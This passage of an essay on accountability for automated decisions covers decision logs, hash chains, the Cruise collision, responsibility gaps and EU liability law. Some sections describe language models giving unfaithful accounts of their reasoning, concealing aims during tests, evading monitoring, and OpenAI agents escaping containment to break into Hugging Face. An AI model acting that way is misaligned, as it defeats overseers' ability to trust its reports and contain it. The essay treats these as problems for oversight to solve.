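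Reviewers can spend more time rechecking some targets than others. In the invented example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals depend on data more than a year old. The eight reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of these, using 50 of their 80 hours and leaving two minutes for each of the other 900. Two minutes is too short for a good check, but this would still be a much better use of the day than spending 4.8 minutes on every proposal.

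A second reviewer who does not see the first verdict cannot be influenced by it. Suppose ten of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and each reviewer catches half of the errors. One reviewer would miss five, while two fully independent reviewers would together miss two or three. But reviewing every proposal twice cuts the time for each review from 4.8 minutes to 2.4, and if both reviewers read the same false label, they may miss the same errors. In the Minab case, the second reviewer would have needed to see the satellite image without the label "naval base".

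A right to delay would let any reviewer put an action on hold until someone answers a specific question. Anyone overruling the hold would have to sign for it. This would not have helped if nobody in the final chain had doubts about the school. If CNN's sources are right, it might have helped with the general warnings about old intelligence, because whoever gave them could have put the affected targets on hold instead of hoping that a commander would listen. Some reviewers would use the right too often, so the rule also needs a quick way to resolve each hold.

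A limit on how many actions reviewers may approve in a day would show when they lack the time to check every proposal. If a check takes 30 minutes, eight reviewers may approve no more than 160 actions a day, and a commander who wants 1,000 has to find more reviewers. The obvious way to evade the limit is to record a two-minute glance as a full check. A high approval rate would not prove that this had happened, because even perfect reviewers would approve 990 of 1,000 proposals if only ten were wrong.

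The operator can also plant errors to test whether its engineers catch them. Airport security systems already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A grid operator could occasionally send its engineers an invented shutdown request with a flaw that a phone call would reveal. If they approve nine out of ten of these requests, their approval is mostly a formality. The software must prevent planted requests from moving real switches, and the operator should use the results to improve training and staffing, not to punish whoever was on duty.

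### Slower review can also cost lives

American planners moved fast because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. A launcher that survives an extra hour can fire in that hour, so a reviewer who delays a sound strike may also cause deaths, though nobody is likely to trace them back to her.

The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The radar had not detected it, and about 20 minutes earlier the soldiers had been told that it was safe to leave their bunkers, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The deaths show the danger of missing a threat, but they are not evidence that careful review of targets leads to deaths, because as far as anyone has reported, no reviewer was holding up a strike on that drone. Soldiers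 had also warned their commanders that the post was poorly protected, so here too people who knew of a problem could not get others to act on it.

Whether a recheck is worth the delay depends on the target. Suppose a 30-minute recheck gives a mobile launcher a 2% chance of firing an attack that kills five people. The delay then causes 0.1 deaths on average. If the recheck also stops one strike in 1,000 from killing 150 people in a building, it prevents 0.15 deaths on average. With these invented figures the recheck is worthwhile, but a somewhat more dangerous launcher would justify skipping it. Waiting is even more dangerous when a missile is incoming, so a ship's crew may sensibly authorise automatic defence in advance.

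A building that cannot move or fire, however, can usually be rechecked before a crisis. The school in Minab had been open for about a decade, and its playground was visible in satellite images. An analyst with a current image could have removed the school from the target list weeks before the war without delaying any strikes.

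## What must be recorded, and who may read the record?

The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the people who chose the targets. A decision record helps only if it contains the right facts and reaches the people who need them.

### What a stranger needs to reconstruct a decision

Suppose one of the grid's detectors sounds at 2 a.m. while no switches are moving. The AI waits for the second detector, as its grant requires, and leaves the grid alone when that one stays silent. A regulator who was asleep at the time should be able to work out from the record what the AI did and why:

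| Item | Sample entry for 14 January |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Detector A: alarm. Switch monitor: no movement. Detector B: no alarm. Raw data attached. |
| Source and age | Detector A, northern section, 3 seconds old. Switch monitor, separate network, 2 seconds old. Work orders, 15 minutes old. Detector B, northern section, 1 second old. |
| Model and settings | Model 3.2 with threshold file 7, unchanged since 1 December |
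| Stated confidence | Chance of attack 9.0% after detector A sounded, about 0.1% after detector B stayed silent |
| Rule applied | With one alarm and no moving switches, wait for detector B and isolate only if it sounds |
| Authority | Grant from the chief executive and the regulator, valid until 31 March |
| Alternatives considered | Isolate at once: rule not met. Request a full shutdown: 9.0% is below 82.6%. |
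| Human actions | Duty engineer R. Lind read the warning at 02:03:10 and phoned the substation at 02:04:30. Staff there saw nothing unusual. |
| Times | Alarm 02:00:03, reply from detector B 02:08:40, case closed 02:08:41. All clocks agreed to within 0.1 seconds at 01:00. |
| Outcome | No isolation. Engineers will look at the case again on 14 April. |

The record must include the inputs as they arrived, because a summary can hide where an error began. A list of the missile counts on American screens in June 1980 would not have shown whether the counts came from the sensors or from a faulty chip at NORAD.

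The record should include the exact model version because an update can change the model's answer, as Han's lending experiment showed. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving every dataset and training run its own identifier, so that engineers can trace a fault to the data that caused it.

Events in a crisis are easier to put in order when the devices recording them have synchronised clocks. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, investigators had to work through thousands of data items to establish the order of events. They wrote that the work would have been much faster if more of the recorders had kept synchronised time.

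Human actions are the easiest part of the record to leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody actually carried out. If the grid log contained only the word "approved", a reader could not tell a two-second click from a ten-minute check. Software should write most of the record automatically, so that nobody has to fill in a logbook while handling the crisis.

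### Decisions not to act

The AI's records should include cases in which it took no action, such as 14 January, when it did nothing to the grid, even if an operator is tempted to leave them out. If the AI logged only its alarms, an auditor would find no record of the attacks it missed, and might conclude that the detector never misses.

The operator also needs records of these cases to check the threshold. Suppose that in 20 windows over several years, one alarm sounded but other readings lowered the AI's estimated probability of an attack to 4%. The AI did nothing because isolating a section is justified only at 5.9%. If three of the 20 later proved to be attacks, the estimate was probably too low, because if 4% were accurate, there would be three or more attacks only about one time in 23.

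Recording one entry an hour produces only 8,760 entries a year. The raw sensor data takes up far more space, but an operator who kept a random 1% of the quiet hours would have only a 1% chance of keeping the data from a missed attack. It is better to keep all the data until an intruder would probably have been discovered, which can take months. In 2025 the security company Dragos reported that hackers linked to China had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small electricity company in Massachusetts.

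### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes it much harder to do this unnoticed. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash.

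In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer:

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:03, detector A sounds | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:00:06, AI waits for detector B | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 02:08:41, detector B silent, AI closes the case | b93a | 40d8 |

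Suppose an engineer changes the time in entry 1 to 02:06:03 to hide how long detector B took to reply. The hash of entry 1 becomes e52b, which does not match the 7c1e stored in entry 2. If he corrects entry 2, its hash also changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3.

An engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate every entry. The new log would look consistent but end in a different hash, such as 91f6. The regulator would notice only if it already had the original hash, 40d8. The operator should therefore send the latest hash to the regulator every hour, which takes almost no effort and reveals no useful detail about the grid.

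A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the AI opened a switch without writing an entry, the chain would still be intact. The hourly entries help a little, since a missing hour would stand out. The switches can also keep their own records on a separate system, which an inspector can compare with the AI's log. A hash chain doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written. It can show that someone later altered an entry but cannot restore the original, so the operator still needs a backup.

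### A model's account of its own reasons

If the grid AI includes a language model, it can write a clear paragraph about why it recommended isolating a section. The operator should keep that paragraph, but it is weak evidence of what caused the recommendation.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

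Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

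In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X, without planting any hints. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o-mini rationalised its answers in this way on 13% of question pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

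Other evidence supports reading the reasoning. In 2025, the research organisation METR made the hints harder, so that a model could use them only by working through several steps in writing. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without it. All of these models are now old, and the results may differ for newer ones.

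An investigator can test the AI's stated reason by running the decision again with one input changed. Suppose the grid AI writes that it recommended isolation because switches were moving. If it makes the same recommendation without the switch reading, the reading was not necessary. The investigator should repeat the test several times, since a language model's output varies from run to run. The test is possible only if the operator has kept the original inputs and model.

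Even a complete log of what a model wrote and did cannot rule out a hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals an aim during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They would add evidence from inside the model, such as the results of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

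That is promising, but the base rate matters here too. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the answers the probe flagged would be deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that this kind of research is not yet mature enough to settle the matter, and that independent inspectors usually cannot access a model's internal workings.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system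 searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. A grid operator has no such list and has to decide what its logs should contain.

Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months would have been too short for the intrusion in Massachusetts.

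Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Engineers can easily overlook this duty because their first instinct after a failure is to fix it.

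The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its logging rules can therefore apply to an AI that protects a civilian grid, but not to one that an army uses only to attack a grid.

#### The new dates

Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, so the earlier date would apply to the grid AI.

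The reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little practical effect on the grid AI before December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that define such systems.

Two further limits matter for the grid. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, and a recital in the original Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A seller might try to describe the grid AI that way, but the argument would be weak because the AI also opens switches to protect transformers.

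### Recorders in automated cars

This problem arose earlier with self-driving cars. When a car has no human driver, its driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision, according to SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body.

UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records the time whenever the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The UN defines the DSSAD's purpose as helping to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver (quoted in Doherty, 2021).

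GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes recommendations for automated driving in general. The recorder would also log when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for and which fallback it uses, and store movement and sensor data from around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN negotiators have since moved this guidance into the annexes of a planned regulation on automated driving.

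An ordinary event data recorder, by contrast, stores physical measurements from around the time of a crash. The UN rules published on EUR-Lex leave out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects the driver's privacy, but an investigator then needs other evidence to connect the data with a particular crash.

### What regulators saw after the Cruise collision

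When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, its cameras recorded the incident in detail. They produced a 45-second video with nine views, one of which showed the dragging. A contractor also took more than 100 photographs and videos at the scene, some of which showed a trail of blood behind the car.

An investigation by Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, describes what happened to this evidence (Cruise, 2024). The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at the company received a notice until 6:28, after the car had uploaded the rest of its data. More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video in these meetings, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

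In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly. They did not ask about the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not bring it up. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption and asked about the dragging.

Cruise sent the full video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) only ten days after their meeting. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October and wrote that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Investigators could not determine which video the DMV had seen at the meeting, because nobody had kept a reliable record of what Cruise played.

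The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, received the video the day after the collision. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise sent it before filing its required one-day report. That report and the ten-day report both left out the dragging, which Cruise first described in a report on 3 November. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million, and it also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes.

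#### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead them. It also thought it implausible that Cruise would send the video to one regulator while hiding it from another, which is a fair argument against a single coordinated plan. But the firm found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging, and it had not interviewed any regulators.

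The party that hires an investigator can limit even a careful investigation. The law firm's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities commission also fined it $112,500. The admission is stronger evidence than the law firm's earlier finding, though a company can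 also have commercial reasons to settle.

Having the car automatically send every regulator the same file would have helped far more than a better recorder, which would not have solved this problem. Regulators also need a written account, because they may not have time to study every video. A timeline listing a collision followed by a fallback manoeuvre would have shown them immediately that the car had moved again after hitting the pedestrian.

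### Early reports under uncertainty

Some of Cruise's false statements began as honest mistakes. At 12:16 a.m., its press staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and the 14-second clip they had did not show it. But Cruise kept giving journalists inaccurate information well into the afternoon, many hours after the full video was available.

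An early incident report should separate what people observed from what they inferred. Cruise could have written that another car had thrown the pedestrian into its vehicle's path, that the available clip showed only part of the event, and that it did not yet know what its car had done afterwards. It could also have listed the missing evidence, including the full video, the contractor's photographs and the accounts of remote operators. Two of those operators later said they had seen the car moving after the impact.

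The same approach would suit an AI company that suspects one of its models has evaded monitoring. The company should preserve the logs and the exact model version before anyone settles on an explanation. The report can then rank the possible explanations, give a confidence level for each, and include any disagreement among the investigators. For example, a gap in the logs might look like deliberate evasion, but a fault in the logging system could also have caused it. If an official's summary leaves out the possible fault, a minister may respond as if the AI were hostile when it is not.

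The company can get to the evidence fastest, but it has strong reasons to prefer a harmless explanation. Its first report should therefore be provisional until an independent evaluator has examined the evidence. The final report should state who decided what to do, when, and on what basis.

Companies could abuse this format by burying bad news under caveats. The report should begin with any known injury and everything the system is known to have done before and after it. Fixed deadlines for updates would also help. NHTSA's rules required an update after ten days and another in the month after a company learned anything materially new.

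### Who should be able to read the record?

If the grid operator holds the only copy of the log, the regulator sees only what the operator chooses to show. A court may order the operator to disclose the rest, but that could take years. An independent inspector should therefore be able to read the full log without the operator's permission.

There are good reasons not to publish everything. The log contains engineers' names and the sensors' locations and settings, and recordings from cars can include passers-by and injured people. But privacy can also be a convenient excuse. People the law firm interviewed said that Cruise's chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, wanted to show reporters only four seconds of video, to spare the public disturbing images of the victim's injuries. Those four seconds showed only the other driver's part in the accident. Cruise eventually used a longer clip, but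 it still ended just before Cruise's own car hit the victim.

Different readers can have different levels of access. The public could see the number of alarms, isolations and known misses each year, and what the operator changed as a result. Hospitals could get an account of any blackout that reached them. The inspector would see everything, including the raw data. If the operator withheld something from the public, it would have to name the specific risk of publishing it, and the inspector would later check whether that risk still existed.

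A second copy also gives hackers a second target. The operator could encrypt the regulator's copy so that two of the regulator's officials have to unlock it together. The operator should not hold one of the keys, because it could then refuse access to the most embarrassing records. The system should also log each time someone opens a file. Cruise knew which employees had opened its incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the dragging, which made it harder to establish who had known what.

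Personal details do not have to stay in the log forever. The operator can keep an engineer's name and a random number in a separate file, put only the file's hash in the chain, and delete the file later without breaking the chain. Without the random number, a reader could calculate the hash of every employee's name and see which one matched.

Military records are the hardest case, because publishing them could reveal how a country finds its targets. But an inspector or a legislative committee with security clearance can read records that the public cannot. For example, the Pentagon could show either one the complete Minab file now, including the interviews and the history of the target label, even if it never publishes the report.

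## Who answers for the decision afterwards?

Even if a complete record shows that an engineer approved a blackout at 2:14 a.m. because two detectors had sounded, someone must still decide whether she deserves a reprimand and who should compensate a patient whose ventilator stopped.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean four things. Someone has to explain the decision, usually whoever holds the evidence. Someone may deserve blame, if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Someone has to pay for the harm, and someone has to correct the system so that it does not fail the same way again.

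These jobs often fall to different people. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail because a careful inspection missed a flaw in the metal. The manufacturer may have to pay even though nobody was careless. An outside laboratory explains the fracture, and the steel supplier changes its process. OpenAI explained its Tumbler Ridge decision within weeks, but the courts are still considering whether it must pay.

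Blame can also hinder the other three. An engineer who expects to lose her job has good reason to say little, and without her account the company may never learn what to fix. Dismissing her can make matters worse, because it looks like a remedy while the fault is still in the software.

### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

A responsibility gap is the claim that nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms caused by a machine that acts on its own. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reached it in five steps:

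1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. If a candle in normal use burns the house down, the user answers for it. If the candle explodes, the maker does.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour. Its makers cannot fully predict what it will do, and some errors are an unavoidable part of how it learns.
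4. Users often cannot supervise the machine either, because it works faster than they do or has better information.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither maker nor user had enough control to deserve the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor until he misses a meeting. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

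The third step is the weakest when applied to the grid. The grid AI does not learn on the job, and its grant lapses when anyone replaces the model. Nobody can predict each false alarm, but the company knows to expect about nine a year. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics are no guarantee against errors and so do not help to assign responsibility. That seems too strong, because a company needs to know the error rate when it decides how much power to give a machine. In another footnote he accepts that a lift maker might answer for selling the lifts without proper warnings, which would leave the gap only for individual actions.

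Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Fighting without this condition treats the enemy as vermin.
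2. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the machine's limits. A truly autonomous machine can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, much as grown children do things their parents never taught them.
3. The commander is not to blame either, because his orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it chose.
4. The machine cannot take the blame, because blame implies possible punishment, and nothing counts as punishing a machine that cannot suffer.
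5. Since nobody can answer for the deaths, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them. His argument applies only to weapons with a similar degree of autonomy. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

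Today's AI agents are far less predictable than artillery, but people can usually still find the human choices behind what they do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben notes that no human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

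### Replies to the gap

One reply is that a person can deserve blame for choosing to use the machine. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 50, and still sends it into a crowded town, has chosen to impose that risk. Sparrow agrees that responsibility passes to the users when the makers have disclosed a weapon's limits, but he thinks this becomes unfair as machines become more autonomous. This objection overlooks that the commander is answering for his own decision to release the weapon. He has more reason not to release it when its behavior is harder to predict.

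On this view, if the risk was reasonable and someone is harmed anyway, nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a patient dies in a well-run operation. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. But if a weapon often killed the wrong people, using it would not be a reasonable risk, and whoever kept using it would be to blame.

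In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what a machine does. Signing cannot make anyone guilty of something they could not have foreseen, but it gives them a strong reason to ask awkward questions first. That is why the grid grant needs the chief executive's signature.

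Groups can answer for harm as well. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for autonomous weapons. A company or a state can also pay for the harm, use its records to explain what happened and change its procedures, even when no single member did anything terrible. DeBardeleben cautions that liability affects the machine only through the organisation, and comes too late unless the organisation has already responded to the risk of liability by putting controls in place. Shareholders or taxpayers who had no say in the decision may also end up paying the fine.

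A scheme can compensate victims without blaming anyone. Matthias points out that insurance and taxes spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and since 1974 New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public scheme regardless of fault. But Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. A scheme that paid families without investigating would not explain what happened or correct what went wrong.

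### The moral crumple zone

For current systems, blaming the wrong person is probably a bigger problem than having too few people to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system.

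Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. As a result, more than a third of the reactor core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

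Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that other people had more control over the conditions in which the operators made their mistake. Designers had left out the indicator, managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and regulators had paid too little attention to how plants maintained their valves.

The Uber crash of March 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the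 company.

Uber's operator deserved some blame, since watching the road was her whole job. But people's attention reliably drifts when they monitor a machine that seldom fails, and Uber could have planned for that. Safety investigators use a substitution test in such cases, asking whether another competent person with the same screen, training and time would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the operator will not prevent the next accident.

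### Who owes what in the grid case

The easiest way to stop blame from sliding down to the control room is to assign the duties before anything goes wrong.

| Role | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as the firm that keeps the work orders | Date every record, state known gaps, send corrections to every user | A false or outdated record that reasonable checks would have caught |
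| Developer of the AI | Measure error rates in realistic conditions, disclose weaknesses, fix new ones | A system that performs worse than the developer claimed |
| Operating company | Check that the detectors fail separately, staff and train the control room, keep the log, carry insurance | Working conditions, payment to the public and correction of the system |
| Authorising officials (the chief executive and the regulator) | Approve the thresholds on stated evidence, withdraw the grant if that evidence changes | The rule itself |
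| Operator on shift | Make the required checks, use what she knows, refuse or delay when in doubt | Her own conduct, given the time and information she had |

Duties are easiest to lose when information passes between two roles. If the data supplier finds a mistake in the work orders, it should remain responsible for the correction until the operating company confirms receipt. A rule like this might have kept the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school from being lost.

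The operating company should compensate the public first and then recover what it can from the other parties. A family whose father died in the blackout should not have to find out which of five parties was at fault before anyone helps them.

#### A false shutdown under a sound rule

Both detectors sound, and the substation staff tell the engineer that they see tampering. If the detectors share 10% of their false alarms, the chance of an attack is 49.5% after the two alarms and about 95% after the staff's report. That is well above the 82.6% she needs, so she approves a shutdown, but it turns out there was no attack.

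About one shutdown in 19 on this evidence would be needless, so one bad result does not show that the engineer was careless. The company should compensate the people the blackout hurt, without blaming her. It should also suspect the detectors, because two fully independent ones would give a false alarm together only about once in 114 years. If this happens in the second year, they probably share a fault. If both ran on one power supply and a simple inspection would have revealed this, the company deserves blame even though the engineer does not.

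#### A missed attack

Suppose the AI leaves the grid alone because the second detector raises no alarm, as in the log entry for 14 January, but this time an intruder wrecks the transformers. If the error rates were reported honestly, the officials who approved the rule knowingly accepted the risk of this loss, and they should defend that choice in public.

The answer would be different if the developer had hidden that the second detector catches only 30% of attacks during storms, and this attack came in a storm. With that figure, the AI would have put the chance of an attack at 6.5% instead of 0.1%, high enough to justify isolating the section. By hiding it, the developer would have deprived the region of its best chance of saving the transformers. But if the true figure was 70%, the chance of an attack would have been only 2.9%, and the AI should still have done nothing. The developer would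 deserve blame for hiding the figure, even though doing so would not have caused the damage.

#### A good result from a breach of the rule

Suppose the engineer approves a full shutdown after a single alarm, without phoning the substation. The attack turns out to be real, and she saves the transformers. But the chance of a real attack after one alarm was only 9.0%, so the same decision would be wrong about ten times in eleven. The company should respond as it would have if the alarm had been false and the region had lost power needlessly. Rewarding her would teach her colleagues to skip the call.

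The response need not be harsh, and the first step should be to ask why she did it. If the telephone was broken, someone should mend it. If a colleague had just seen a stranger at the controls, she had better evidence than the rule allowed for, and the officials should change the rule.

If the AI breaks the daily limit on isolations and happens to stop an attack, the officials should suspend its grant until engineers know why the limit failed.

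### Judging by what people knew then

A court or an employer judges a crisis decision after learning how it ended. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of that group found the city negligent.

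American courts often test negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a backup radio costs $30,000 a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of preventing a $20 million loss. It saves $20,000 a year on average, so by this test a company may reasonably do without it. After a disaster, jurors can forget the 1 in 1,000 and compare $30,000 with $20 million. Htin thinks the problem is worse with AI, because when nobody can explain why a model failed, a court may have no evidence of fault except the bad outcome.

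Responsibility has to depend on both what people knew at the time and what they should have found out. Otherwise a manager could escape blame by never opening the test reports. The decision record matters because it preserves the probabilities, warnings and alternatives as they looked then.

Following an approved rule should usually protect the operator on shift from punishment. She needs to know that the company will support her if she does what it told her to do, and she will report mistakes more readily if she can do so safely. American aviation works partly this way. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty.

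The case for protecting companies is weaker. Texas gives developers a safe harbour from liability if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, according to Htin. This rewards careful work and gives developers a clear standard to meet. But a company can complete all the framework's paperwork and still know about a dangerous flaw. Protection should therefore end once someone knows the rule is failing, and it should never reduce what victims receive. It also should not cover the officials who approved the rule, because their job was to decide whether it was any good.

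### How the law divides the burden

#### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

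Several of the directive's rules are relevant to the grid AI. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a maker cannot disclaim responsibility for what the product learns. If a product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts as evidence of a defect. A company that builds an AI for its own use counts as a manufacturer. No manufacturer can use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

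Disclosure is meant to help people who cannot inspect the software. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

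The directive leaves some gaps in liability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which seems close to Matthias's case of a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Following the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, or loss of private data. A patient harmed by a needless blackout might succeed, but a factory that lost a day's production could not claim under the directive. If nobody liable can pay, member states may use compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

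#### California and Britain

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the responsibility gap by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

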